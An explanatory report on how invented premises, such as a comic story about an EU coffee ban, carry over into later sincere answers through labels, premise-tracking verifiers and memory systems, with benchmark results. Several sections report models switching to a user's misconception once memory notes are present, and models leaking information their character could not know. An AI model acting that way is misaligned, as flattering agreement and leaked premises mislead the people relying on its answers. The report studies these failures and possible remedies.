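Zhang wrote 480 scenes and gave each a twin that differed only in the fact hidden from the character. Net use, the measure of leakage, is the share of replies that mention the scene's own fact minus the share that mention the twin's, so lucky guesses cancel out. Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 66.7 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for speech that the scene marked as inaudible. Ten of the 11 models correctly reported, in at least 87 percent of scenes, that the character could not understand the speech, but net use in those scenes was still 68.4 points.

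Clearer labels reduced leakage but did not prevent it. Marking each utterance as not understood lowered net use by 21.6 points compared with the language list alone. Adding a sentence saying that the character does not speak the language lowered it by 32.7 points, but six of the models still leaked at 39 to 69 points. Letting the models reason before answering made almost no difference for unknown languages. It made a modest difference for inaudible speech, mostly because of one model, Qwen3.8-27B. Models asked to write the line as the scene's author leaked nearly as much as they did when role-playing the character.

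Leading commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in the main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. They still repeated what the character was allowed to know in about 99 percent of replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, at 26.0 points with the language list and 35.8 with the more explicit marking. More reasoning effort reduced the language-list figure to 3.0. These results are a good reason not to assume that the failures of small models in older experiments also apply to the strongest current ones.

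Good behavior disappeared worryingly easily in some models. Gemma-4-31B's net use of inaudible speech was 0 points in one prompt format but rose to 62 when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. For Qwen3.8-27B, the main problem was the character description, and changing only that raised net use from 9 to 68. Both effects recurred on 96 new scenes, with rises from 0 to 96 for Gemma and from 6 to 72 for Qwen. Changing the system prompt, character description, layout and question together raised net use from 0 to 21 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 in Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the other four commercial models stayed at or below 1.

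None of these changes made the information any less off-limits. A label such as "this is fiction" that works in a developer's tests may therefore stop working after the prompt is redesigned, and users who write their own labels will word and place them in many different ways.

### Withholding the text

Zhang's most effective remedy was to keep the hidden content out of the model's input. The game software already records what each character can see and hear, so it can replace a hidden event with the part the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Net use of hidden information fell from 60.7 points to zero, averaged over the open-weight models and four kinds of hidden information. Use of permitted information was unchanged.

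Deleting the event entirely also stopped the leak, but the character then reported the observable part in only 32 percent of replies, compared with 100 percent when the software left a description of it. Asking the model to do the filtering was worse. In one comparison, this lowered the use of permitted private messages by 41.2 points, because the model removed things the character was entitled to know.

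Withholding a premise also keeps it from subtly influencing the answer. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes models that wrote stories after being given a secret word and told not to reveal it. Claude Opus 4.6, given the word "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When models were told to actively hide the word, their stories avoided its associations so consistently that the avoidance was also detectable. A label that forbids using a premise may affect a sincere answer in a similar way. The model might not mention the ban in its reply about coffee but still add an unnecessary warning about customs.

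A chat assistant has a harder job than a game because it has to work out whether the user's latest message belongs to the story, whereas a game has a record of who was in the room. If the assistant withholds the story at the wrong moment, the story's next paragraph will leave out the ban.

### How far to rely on a label

Labels are weakest when a developer trains a model on the labelled text. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on invented documents, each preceded and followed by a strongly worded notice that its contents were untrue. The model later identified the claims as fictional only about 9 percent of the time, although Penman writes that models easily understand such notices when they appear in a conversation. A separate component that adjusts the training updates raised the figure to about 91 percent, but it has to be built in advance for each model. A company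 that trains on its users' chats cannot rely on the word "fiction" at the top of the coffee story to keep the ban out of the model's general knowledge.

Within a conversation, a label is worth adding because it takes only a few words and leaves the story intact. The small shifts after Lampinen and colleagues' two stories also suggest that open pretence limits carryover. But a label alone is a poor safeguard when a wrong answer could do harm. Nobody has measured how often a labelled story still leads to a wrong answer, and Zhang's results show how much compliance can depend on layout.

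The label may help more if both the model and the software use it. Software that stores a label with each premise or saved memory could use it to decide when to hide the coffee story from the model and when to restore it. But if the user asks whether any of the story is true, the model has to read both the story and its label, so hiding the story is not an option and the model has only the label to rely on.

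## Keeping a record of which premises are in force

A premise record lists every premise in one place and shows whether it is in force, and software can check the record before every reply. A label, by contrast, stays wherever the user or the software put it, and the model has to connect it with everything the premise led to.

The idea comes from philosophy and early AI. Charles Hamblin, in *Fallacies* (1970), gave each speaker a commitment store, a public list of the statements the speaker has made or accepted. A statement enters the speaker's store, and also the listener's unless the listener objects. A retraction removes it. Nobody need believe what is in the store, so it can hold a point granted for the sake of argument. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores the reasons for each conclusion. When an assumption is dropped, the program withdraws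 the conclusions that depended on it and have no other valid reason.

Researchers still use commitment stores. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran political debates between people and language models. A model sorted each sentence into one of six moves, such as claim, concede or retract, and updated the speaker's list of commitments. None of the six moves is for supposing something.

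### A verifier that runs beside the model

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks whether a model's next reply rests on premises still in force, combining commitment stores with Doyle's approach to withdrawal. A language model called the Interpreter reads each message, sorts its content into eight operations and identifies the claims involved. A rule-based engine then updates the record.

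The operation "observe" records a fact, and "hypothesize" records a guess. "Support" and "undermine" add evidence for or against a claim, "revise" withdraws it, and "resolve" settles it. "Question" records an open question, and "expand awareness" adds an idea that nobody had considered.

One of the researchers' invented conversations shows how the record works. Three engineers are trying to find out why logins and payments are failing. Carol guesses that Redis, a data store that several services share, is causing the login errors. Alice notices that the errors are the wrong type for that, then rejects the guess.

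| Component | What it holds | Entries for Carol's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility model | The situations that are still possible, ranked by how plausible each speaker finds them | Situations where Redis caused the login errors rise in the ranking, then fall, then disappear |
| Argumentation framework | The claims, which claims attack which, and a label for each: active, weakened, abandoned or resolved | The error type attacks the guess, whose label changes from active to weakened to abandoned |
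| Commitment record | Who has publicly committed to what | The guess is Carol's and the error type is Alice's |
| Dependencies | What each claim rests on | The guess rests on an earlier report of Redis timeouts |

To check a reply, the engine starts from the record of the claim it makes and follows the dependencies to everything that claim rests on:

$$\text{reply } c \text{ is grounded} \iff Dep^*(\alpha_c) \subseteq S$$

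Here $\alpha_c$ is the record of the reply's claim, $Dep^*(\alpha_c)$ is that record together with everything it rests on, directly or indirectly, and $S$ is the set of records labelled active or resolved. The engine rejects a reply if any premise its claim rests on, directly or indirectly, has been abandoned, or if the claim has no record.

The check uses only the labels and the dependencies, without a language model. But something must first match the reply to the right record, and the researchers' proofs assume this match is correct.

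### What happens when a premise falls

When a speaker withdraws a premise, the engine labels it abandoned but keeps the record. It can then follow the dependencies backwards and report every conclusion that rested on the premise, directly or through other conclusions. The engine doesn't need to relabel these conclusions, and doesn't, because any reply based on them now has an abandoned premise in its chain and fails the check.

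In another invented conversation, a team chooses a software library on the assumption that a plan for long-running documents is unconfirmed. When the company confirms the plan, the engine flags the choice of library for review. It does not flag the team's objection to building the software from scratch, because that objection rested on a six-week deadline.

He and colleagues prove that this search returns exactly the records with a recorded path to the withdrawn premise, and that the remaining active records don't attack one another. Both results are about the record, so they apply to the conversation only if the Interpreter has classified each utterance correctly and listed the right dependencies. If it failed to link the customs officers to the coffee ban, the record of the officers would stay active after the ban was withdrawn, even though the guarantee held.

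The result about attacks is also weaker than it sounds, because the engine achieves it by removing every attacked record from good standing. Under the researchers' definitions, a new value that contradicts an old one only by implication is recorded as another observation, so both can remain active.

The verifier is also stricter than Doyle's program because it requires every recorded support for a conclusion to hold. If a conclusion has two independent reasons, either of which would be enough, and loses one, Doyle's program keeps the conclusion but the verifier rejects it. For a user who wants to keep that conclusion, the rejection is an over-correction.

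### Tests on revised facts

The main tests used five answering models, from the small Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o. In ReviseQA, the model gets a logic problem whose premises change seven times, and it must judge the conclusion again after each change. The other test, from MemoryAgentBench, gives the model between 455 and 18,332 numbered facts. Later facts replace 35 to 40 percent of them, and the questions are about the current values. Each question requires either a single fact or a chain of facts.

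The models answered from the whole text, from statements found by an ordinary text search, or from statements that the verifier selected. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A ReviseQA problem counts as correct only if all seven verdicts are right. GPT-4o read the whole text only for the shortest list of facts.

| Test | Answering model | Whole text | Text search | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
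| ReviseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 14.9 | 20.2 |
| ReviseQA | GPT-4o | 16.1 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| Replaced facts, one fact needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 46.3 | 97.5 |
| Replaced facts, one fact needed | GPT-4o | 40.0 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| Replaced facts, chain needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 | 4.0 | 64.2 |
| Replaced facts, chain needed | GPT-4o | 6.0 | 13.0 | 73.8 |

Some of the improvement comes from selecting better among the current premises, rather than from leaving out withdrawn ones. On ReviseQA, the text search used the problem as it stood after each change, so better selection must account for most of the verifier's lead over it.

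He and colleagues isolated the effect of withdrawing replaced facts by running the same text search on all the facts and then on only those still in force. GPT-4o-mini's score on single-fact questions rose from 70.8 to 98.0 percent, a gain due entirely to hiding the outdated facts. On chain questions it rose from 6.5 to 22.8 percent. The verifier's own method, which follows links from one fact to the next, raised the chain score to 71.5 percent.

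The verifier figures in the table also don't measure the Interpreter, because the engine received the changes in structured form from the benchmarks. When GPT-4o had to extract them from the raw text, accuracy differed by at most 2.3 percentage points on ReviseQA. On the two shorter lists of facts, it differed by at most 1.5 points for the three models tested. On ReviseQA, the Interpreter recorded a removal for 4,355 of the 4,361 changes that withdrew a premise the conclusion depended on.

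But ReviseQA states each edit explicitly, and the numbered facts come with a rule that a higher-numbered fact overrides a lower one. A user who asks about her luggage after a coffee story doesn't say that the premises have changed.

BEAM, a set of 20 long conversations with 400 questions, is closer to ordinary chat. When part of the evidence had later changed, the verifier scored 0.249 on a scale from 0 to 1 and retrieval scored 0.202, a difference that was statistically clear for three of the five models. When nothing had changed, the scores were almost equal, at 0.347 for the verifier and 0.353 for retrieval.

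### What the Interpreter gets wrong

Another test measured how well different models perform the Interpreter's job. The researchers separately scored the four of 13 turns in the engineers' conversation where a claim's standing changes or a new idea comes in. Given full definitions of the operations and a summary of the current record, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 63 percent of all turns exactly right, but only 30 percent of those four. GPT-4o labelled 52 percent of all turns and 50 percent of the four exactly right.

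These percentages come from five runs on one invented conversation, and many of the wrong answers were partly right. On the conversation about the software library, Claude labelled 75 percent of the important turns exactly right. Both models are older, and a current one would probably do better. The results still suggest that most mistakes will happen before the engine runs, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

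With correct dependencies, the engine found exactly the conclusions that a withdrawn step affected in all 64 cases, which were drawn from medical and financial files. A search that stopped at direct dependents was right in only 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read only the relevant chain, and 61 when it read the full file of about 51,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The engine's main advantage over a good model on this task is that it needs no model call and always gives the same result.

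Creating the record takes far more tokens than using it. On the replaced facts, the verifier's prompts averaged 97 to 174 tokens, compared with 753 to 811 for text search and up to 114,500 for the whole text. The engine finds the dependents of a withdrawn premise in less than a millionth of a second, even after 2,000 turns. But the Interpreter used 96,600 tokens to process a list of about 6,000 tokens. The researchers calculate that the record starts to save tokens overall after about 16 questions, compared with rereading the whole list each time. Compared with text search, it would take more than 130 questions. A short chat with one sincere question at the end would fall far short of either number.

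All the question-answering tests use the record to choose what the model reads before it answers, and none measures how often the verifier catches a bad reply after the model writes it. The premises are replaced facts, edited logic problems and revised statements, and none are fictional.

### Isolated branches for hypotheticals

The verifier has no operation for supposing something. An observation requires a sincere assertion, and a hypothesis has to explain something surprising. If the Interpreter entered the coffee ban as either, the ban would become active. The verifier would then approve the reply "customs officers will take your coffee" because it would rest on active records, even though this is the carryover the verifier was meant to catch.

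Withdrawing the ban before the Paris question would prevent this but would damage the story. The engine never reinstates an abandoned record, so when the user asked for another paragraph, the ban would have to enter as a new record. The emptied suitcases and the minister's quote would still depend on the old record, so they would fail the check.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *5W1H+Which*, propose a structure that suits fiction better, although they designed it for indexes of company documents. Their index would keep each hypothetical in an isolated branch:

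$$F = \langle \text{base}, \Delta, \text{assumptions}, \text{scope}, \text{outputs} \rangle$$

- The base is a fixed snapshot of the facts on record when the branch opens.
- $\Delta$ is the change the branch makes to those facts.
- The assumptions are the premises that the branch adds.
- The scope limits where the change applies, and every other fact stays as it was.
- The outputs are the conclusions reached inside the branch, marked to show which ones depend on the added assumptions.

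In their example, a company asks how maintenance would change if a service moved to the cloud next year. The index would work out the consequences in a branch without storing them as facts about the company. Only independent evidence that the move had happened could change the factual record.

Liu and colleagues, like Doyle, let a conclusion have several independent supports and don't treat the loss of support as proof of the opposite. So in the Paris question, setting the ban aside doesn't show that coffee is allowed, and the model still needs the real customs rules.

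The branch is only a proposal. The researchers say they have run no experiments, and they list isolating hypothetical branches among the tasks for a future evaluation.

### The coffee story in a branch

Suppose chat software kept such branches. The user mentions the beans she is bringing as a wedding present, then asks for the story.

| What happens | Change to the record | What the model reads from the record |
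|---|---|---|
| She mentions the beans | The beans enter the base as a fact | The beans |
| She asks for a news story about a coffee ban | The software opens a branch from the current facts, with the ban as its change and the story as its scope | The beans and the ban |
| The model writes the story | Two conclusions enter the branch, both resting on the ban: officers empty suitcases, and cafés serve chicory | The beans, the ban and both conclusions |
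| "I fly to Paris tomorrow, may I pack coffee?" | The software pauses the branch, and the flight enters the base | The beans and the flight |
| The model answers from the real customs rules | The answer enters the base | The beans, the flight and the answer |
| She asks for one more paragraph of the story | The software resumes the branch | The beans, the ban and both conclusions |

The travel answer can take her two kilos of beans into account without being influenced by the ban. The travel answer also doesn't affect the new paragraph, because the branch uses the facts as they stood when it opened. The model would still need the story's text to match its style, and the software would have to hide and restore that text along with the branch.

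The dependencies also help within the story. If the user decides that the cafés should serve barley coffee instead, the software can withdraw the chicory and everything that depends on it while keeping the ban in force. A general instruction to discard prior assumptions wouldn't protect the ban. If she asks "Wait, is any of that true?", the software can give the model a list of the claims in the branch, marked as invented, so it doesn't have to work from the story alone.

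The fixed base has a drawback. If the user asks for a paragraph in which she lands in Paris with her beans, the branch contains the beans but not tomorrow's flight. The software would have to copy selected facts into the branch or open a new one, and then decide which old conclusions still hold.

### Finding the edges of the frame

The table works only if the software can detect when the frame closes and reopens, which is the hardest part. Liu and colleagues give each query a response mode that separates factual questions from hypothetical ones, but the mode is an input to their system, and they don't explain how to infer it from an ordinary remark about luggage.

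A wrong entry can do harm whether it records fiction as fact or fact as fiction. If the software files the ban as a fact, the model receives a short, official-looking statement that the EU has banned coffee, without the comic story that would have shown the ban was fictional. If the software files the beans as part of the story, the model ignores them in its travel answer. If the software takes the Paris question for a line of dialogue, the model answers it within the story.

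These errors could also persist. A model that rereads the whole transcript could correct the mistake at any turn, because the transcript shows that the ban came from a story, whereas a model that reads the record gets only the earlier decision. The software by He and colleagues also writes a summary of the record back into the context, where the Interpreter reads it before classifying the next message. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's overall score on the engineers' conversation from 0.85 to 0.91 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the researchers did not test the effect of a wrong summary. A wrong summary could be harmful, since a ledger with room for only one interpretation increased contamination in the Meta researchers' experiment.

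If the software kept the user's own words beside each entry, the model could check doubtful entries against them. The software could also mark an entry as undecided. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, a claim with an unknown result on a required check can't support a formal conclusion, though people can still look it up. Applying this rule would keep an undecided entry about the ban out of the travel answer, but it would also exclude an undecided entry about the beans.

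Mistaken claims need their own rule about who can withdraw them. When He and colleagues built the record for BEAM, they kept a user's commitment active if only the assistant had contradicted it. That rule suits preferences and plans, because a model shouldn't be able to cancel them. But if a user said "Now that the EU has banned coffee" and the assistant corrected her, the ban would stay active in the record until she withdrew it herself.

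## Deciding what a memory system stores and uses

A premise record covers one conversation. A memory system also stores selected statements, but it keeps them after the conversation that would explain them has ended.

### From a chat to a saved note

Memory systems generally work in four steps.

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the chat and writes down what seems worth keeping, usually as short sentences about the user. ChatGPT may do this after each message and Claude at the end of a session, according to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*.
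2. **Storage.** The software keeps the notes as a list, or as a graph that links people, events and facts.
3. **Retrieval.** The software selects notes for a new chat, often those closest in meaning to the user's message. Many assistants skip this step and use every note.
4. **Insertion.** The software places the notes in the text that the model reads before the user's message, often as a bulleted list.

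A supposition or joke can lose its context at extraction, when pages of text are reduced to a line. The note "User asked for a comic news story about an invented EU coffee ban" would be harmless in any later chat, but the extractor might instead store "User is worried about the EU coffee ban", which is shorter and sounds more like a fact about her. Retrieval then selects this note because it mentions coffee and the EU, and insertion places it beside true facts such as her home city.

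*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same loss with a mistaken claim. A user suggests that a knee normally bends to 115 degrees, and the assistant calls this a sensible maximum for someone who puts safety and comfort first. The memory system saves only that the user thinks 115 degrees is the maximum. With that note in its context, a model later gives 115 degrees as the normal limit, when the correct answer is 135.

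### Memories in the wrong conversation

Pulipaka and colleagues tested how 18 models use notes already in their context. Their benchmark has 500 samples, each with a question and between 4 and 16 invented notes about a user. In 200 samples, some notes concern a part of the user's life unrelated to the question, such as her schooling when she asks about her health. In another 200, a note records a belief or trait, but the question calls for an objective answer. In the last 100, the notes help answer the question.

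A judge model scored each reply to the first 400 samples from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence from the notes, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Each model answered every sample three times and failed the sample if any reply failed, so a model whose replies each had a one in five chance of failing would fail about half the samples. On the 100 useful-memory samples, each model answered once and failed if it used only some of the relevant notes.

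The table gives the percentage of samples failed by five of the models, and the median for all 18.

| Model | Notes from the wrong domain | Notes that invite agreement | Useful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
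| Median of 18 models | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

The researchers built the samples with an automated search that favored combinations of notes and questions on which models failed, so these failure rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday chats. The researchers describe the wrong-domain samples as deliberately hard, but consider the agreement samples close to realistic use.

Controls suggest that the notes themselves cause much of the failure. When the researchers randomly swapped notes between samples, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Switching memory off also reduced agreement substantially. Six people compared replies from eight of the models and ranked those models in nearly the same order as the judge did.

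The useful-memory samples show why a low failure rate on the other two sets can mislead. GPT-4o rarely used notes in the wrong conversation, but it failed to make full use of relevant notes in more than half of these samples. Claude Opus 4.5 misused notes only slightly more often and almost always used the relevant ones, so a model can avoid misusing memory without ignoring it. Across the 18 models, misuse and neglect of memory were only weakly related.

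### What a stricter filter costs

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried to reduce the failures with prompts and filters. One filter let a note through only if its similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60 percent cut average wrong-domain failures from 50 to 0 percent and agreement failures from 88 to 14 percent. But failures on useful notes rose from 20 to 97 percent, little better than with no memory.

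In a gentler filter, a language model chose the notes. Wrong-domain failures fell from 50 to 31 percent, but failures on useful notes rose from 19 to 27 percent. Agreement hardly changed, probably because a note about the user's belief on a topic looks relevant to a question on that topic.

The prompts had a similar trade-off. Telling five leading models to ignore notes unless strictly necessary reduced misuse but also suppressed helpful personalization. The best balance came from a prompt that another model had revised using examples of failures. It instructed the answering model to sort notes by relevance and never treat the user's beliefs as facts.

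How a memory system arranges its notes also matters. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in Language Models via Structured Memory* (2026) reports tests of seven leading models on PersistBench, with the same notes grouped by domain. Fixed groups reduced wrong-domain leakage in six of the models, and groups adapted to the notes reduced it in all seven.

None of these filters is designed to solve the coffee user's problem. A real coffee ban would matter to a packing question about Paris, so a filter that selects by topic would keep her note, and grouping would file it under travel. The instruction not to treat beliefs as facts comes closest to helping, but the note records a belief she never held.

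### Memory compared with the full chat

Bensal and colleagues asked whether a memory system makes a model more likely to repeat a user's mistake than the original chat would. Their benchmark, MIST, draws on 398 science and medicine questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each question, a language model invented a misconception that would lead someone to the wrong option, or for each dilemma, a moral norm that would do the same. Two models then simulated a conversation in which the user expressed it.

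The model under test later received the question in one of three ways: alone, after the whole conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had made from the conversation. The main measure is:

$$\text{sycophancy} = P\bigl(y_i = y_i^* \mid y_i^0 = \hat{y}_i\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the correct answer to question $i$, $y_i^0$ is the model's answer with nothing else in its context, $y_i$ is its answer in the tested condition, and $y_i^*$ is the wrong option that the user's belief favors. The measure is the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's option. The table gives percentages for the full chat and two of the memory systems.

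| Model | Science, full chat | Science, Mem0 | Moral, full chat | Moral, Mem0 | Moral, Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 1.6 | 40.2 | 15.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 6.4 | 55.3 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 16.2 | 69.8 | 31.8 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 46.7 | 17.3 |

The researchers' headline figure, a 25-fold increase, is Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise from 1.6 to 40.2 percent on the moral dilemmas. It isn't typical of factual questions like the Paris question. In a separate set of five runs, GPT-5.2 switched to the wrong option on 4.8 percent of the science questions even with no conversation in its context, because its answers vary between tries. With Mem0 it switched on 6.9 percent, so the notes added about two points. On the dilemmas, it switched on 1.0 percent with no conversation and 41.2 percent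 with Mem0. A user's moral norm isn't a factual mistake, though, so some of the movement towards it may be ordinary deference to the user's values.

The science figures also contain an inconsistency. Switching to the user's option is one way of abandoning the right answer, so the abandonment rate should be at least as high as the sycophancy rate. For GPT-5.2 with Mem0, the reported rates are 5.6 percent for abandonment and 7.8 percent for sycophancy. The moral results don't have this problem.

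The abstract of an ICLR workshop version of *Recalling Too Well* reports that memory raised sycophancy on science questions to between two and four times the full-chat rate. But in the full paper, the ratios range from 0.9 (MiniMax 2.5 with MemOS) to 2.5 (Qwen 3.5 with Mem0). The workshop abstract also describes a creative writing test that the full paper omits. With memory, 87 to 91 percent of the output matched irrelevant preferences that the user had expressed earlier, compared with 47 to 55 percent when the model read the chat itself. Here, real preferences carried over into creative work, the reverse of the coffee problem.

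### Saving the assistant's side of the conversation

Bensal and colleagues trace much of the increase to extraction. Mem0 and MemOS take their notes mainly from the user's messages, so they tend to lose the assistant's objections. On the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 using Mem0 switched in 43.7 percent of cases when the assistant had supported the user and 42.1 percent when it had pushed back. With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, the rates were 24.8 percent after support and 15.7 percent after pushback.

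A retraction by the user worked much better. Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9 percent when the user accepted the assistant's criticism. As a precaution, the coffee user might therefore write "that was only a story" before closing the chat. But she has no mistake to admit, so she is unlikely to think of it, and nobody has tested whether a memory system would include such a remark in its notes.

The researchers tried three remedies on Mem0, the system with the most consistent sycophancy. The first was a warning in the prompt that notes may reflect opinions or misconceptions. The second relabelled the assistant's turns as user messages so that Mem0 would extract notes from them too. The third replaced extraction with a prose summary, written by GPT-5.2, that preserved who had said what. The summaries were 15 to 25 percent of the chat's length, about the same length as the notes they replaced.

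To check that the remedies did not damage memory, they also measured recall on LoCoMo-MC10, a multiple-choice test about ten very long dialogues. The Mem0 figures match those for GPT-5.2, so the comparison apparently covers only that model. The first two rows give the percentage of sycophancy, where lower is better, and the last gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Mem0 | With a warning | With the assistant's turns | Summary instead |
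|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science misconceptions | 7.8 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Moral norms | 41.0 | 26.5 | 20.3 | 12.8 |
| Recall of long dialogues | 73.6 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 |

The summary did best on all three. On the dilemmas, its sycophancy rate was still twice the full chat's 6.1 percent, but on science it did as well as the full chat. Its gain in recall is small and comes from only ten dialogues. The researchers note that their summaries cannot reconcile old information with new, so a change of address would leave both addresses in memory.

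Extracting memories from the assistant's turns could backfire when those turns contain fiction. In MIST, they contain objections to the user's mistake, but in the coffee chat they contain the invented customs officers, emptied suitcases and minister's quote. Relabelling them as user messages would give the extractor pages of detail about the ban, apparently all from the user. A summary that records who said what is more promising, because it could mention that the user asked for a story. But in the Meta researchers' experiment with ambiguous requests, most summaries presented an open question as settled, and a summarizer could drop the word "story" in the same way.

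### Checking whether each memory helps

Another approach leaves the stored notes unchanged and checks them just before the model reads them. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built 1,700 test questions around 20 simulated users to measure over-personalization, which they divide into irrelevant use of personal details, excessive agreement and repetition. They tested six models with five memory methods and found that adding memory lowered a model's score by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same general pattern in 13 models.

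Part of the cause is that memory systems usually return something. When a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, the system still retrieves notes about her, most only slightly similar to the question. The models also gave retrieved notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

Hu and colleagues doubted that a similarity threshold could solve this, because some misleading notes are very similar to the question. Their remedy, Self-ReCheck, gives a language model the question and one note at a time, and asks whether the note would actually help:

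$$\mathcal{M}' = \{\, m_i \in \mathcal{M} \mid f_\theta(q, m_i) = 1 \,\}$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of retrieved notes, $q$ is the user's question, and $f_\theta$ is the checking model's verdict, which is 1 if it judges a note helpful. The answering model receives only $\mathcal{M}'$, the notes judged helpful.

With Qwen3-8B, the check improved over-personalization scores by an average of 29 percent across the five memory methods. Scores on LoCoMo, which tests recall of long dialogues, rose by 3 percent, so the check did not remove much that the model needed. Before the check, Qwen3-8B averaged about 39 points with memory, compared with 74 without it. If the 29 percent is relative to the old scores, as it appears to be, the check raised the average with memory to about 50 and recovered only roughly a third of the loss. The researchers say the gain holds across models, but the detailed results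 cover only this small one.

Self-ReCheck has a model judge whether a note is helpful, but the model cannot check whether the note is true. A note about a coffee ban would be very helpful before a flight to Paris, so the model would probably approve it. The model might do better if extraction had preserved a label on the note, such as "from a story".

### Checking a note before saving it

A filter at the point of writing can stop a bad note before any later chat reads it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, test each candidate note against its source. A language model rates how well the source supports the note, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported), and repeats the rating several times. The software saves the note $m$ only if the average is high enough:

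$$\text{save } m \iff \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \ge \tau$$

Here $s_k$ is the $k$-th rating. Zhang and Li recommend five ratings ($K = 5$) and a threshold $\tau$ of 0.7.

The test used equal numbers of correct and altered facts, so a system that saved everything would have a memory that was 50 percent wrong. On short artificial texts, the gate reduced this to 1.2 percent with Qwen2.5-32B and kept every correct fact. On two sets of long conversations from existing datasets, the share of wrong facts fell only to 34.1 and 36.7 percent. On the first of these sets, the gate saved 15 of 50 altered facts and 29 of 50 correct ones. It rejected the other 42 percent of correct facts mainly because speakers had only implied them or spread them over many turns. Llama 3.3 70B did better on that set, with 19.0 percent of saved facts wrong and 32 percent of correct ones rejected.

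The conversation tests were also easier than real use because Zhang and Li had already put the correct facts in memory, so the gate could compare an altered fact with the right version. If a coffee ban came up in conversation for the first time, a memory system would have nothing to compare it with.

The alterations changed a single detail, such as making someone move from Germany instead of Sweden. A premise from a story isn't this kind of extraction error. If the extractor wrote "The EU has banned coffee", several paragraphs in the source would support it, and the gate might save it. The gate has a better chance of rejecting "User is worried about the EU coffee ban", because the user never expressed worry.

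*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts notes as it writes them, keeping lasting facts, particular events and rules of behavior in separate stores. In the paper's example, a memory system records that ibuprofen can trigger asthma symptoms and that a friend's headache improved after the friend took it. If these notes are stored together, the friend's experience can turn into a general claim that ibuprofen is good for headaches, and the model may recommend it to a user with asthma. MemGuard keeps the two apart, estimates which kinds of note a new question needs, and links related notes so that the model can still combine them.

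On HaluMem, a test of errors in memory systems, 89.5 percent of the notes MemGuard extracted were accurate, compared with 61.9 percent for the best rival. Some of this lead came from the set-up, because the rivals used GPT-4o and MemGuard used GPT-4.1 mini with a different judge. In a repeat with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, MemGuard's accuracy was 74.5 percent. Although MemGuard's notes were more accurate than MemOS's, it answered only 59.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for MemOS. MemGuard was also slower, taking an average of 17.8 seconds to write ten notes, compared with about 0.2 for MemOS.

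Sorting memories by kind could protect the coffee user if the extractor filed the story as an event, such as "asked for a news story about an invented coffee ban". But MemGuard has no category for fiction or supposition, so the extractor could still file the ban itself among the lasting facts.

DyadMem, another memory system, aims to close this gap with a rule against storing "my boss is a vampire" as a fact. The sentence would pass a test of support because the user did write it. The rule depends on how she meant it, which a model can infer from general knowledge in the vampire example. A coffee ban is plausible, so the extractor would have to notice that the user had asked for a story.

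### Whether the benchmarks contain fiction

None of these benchmarks lists fiction or hypotheticals among the conversations that memories come from. PersistBench starts from finished notes about preferences, beliefs and personal history, so it doesn't test extraction. MIST's users sincerely hold their misconceptions. The notes in OP-Bench come from dialogues about the speakers' lives, and ConsistencyGate's false facts are altered details. OP-Bench does include questions with a false premise, such as whether the assistant remembers the user's year abroad when she never mentioned one, but these test whether the model goes along with a false claim about what it remembers.

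The missing test would have a user request a story, let the memory system write its notes, and then ask a sincere question in a new chat. It would also include a user who returns a week later for the next chapter. A system that saved nothing fictional would answer the packing question correctly but would have no record of the novelist's invented laws. Of the notes discussed here, only the long one, which records that the user asked for a story about an invented ban, works for both users.

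## Letting users review and delete memories

If a memory system saves a note such as "User is worried about the EU coffee ban", the user can delete it. She is well placed to do so because she knows the ban came from a story, while the software may have no record of that. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users view and delete stored memories. But this stops carryover only if the user opens the list, recognizes the note as the cause of a bad answer, and removes every copy.

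### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer

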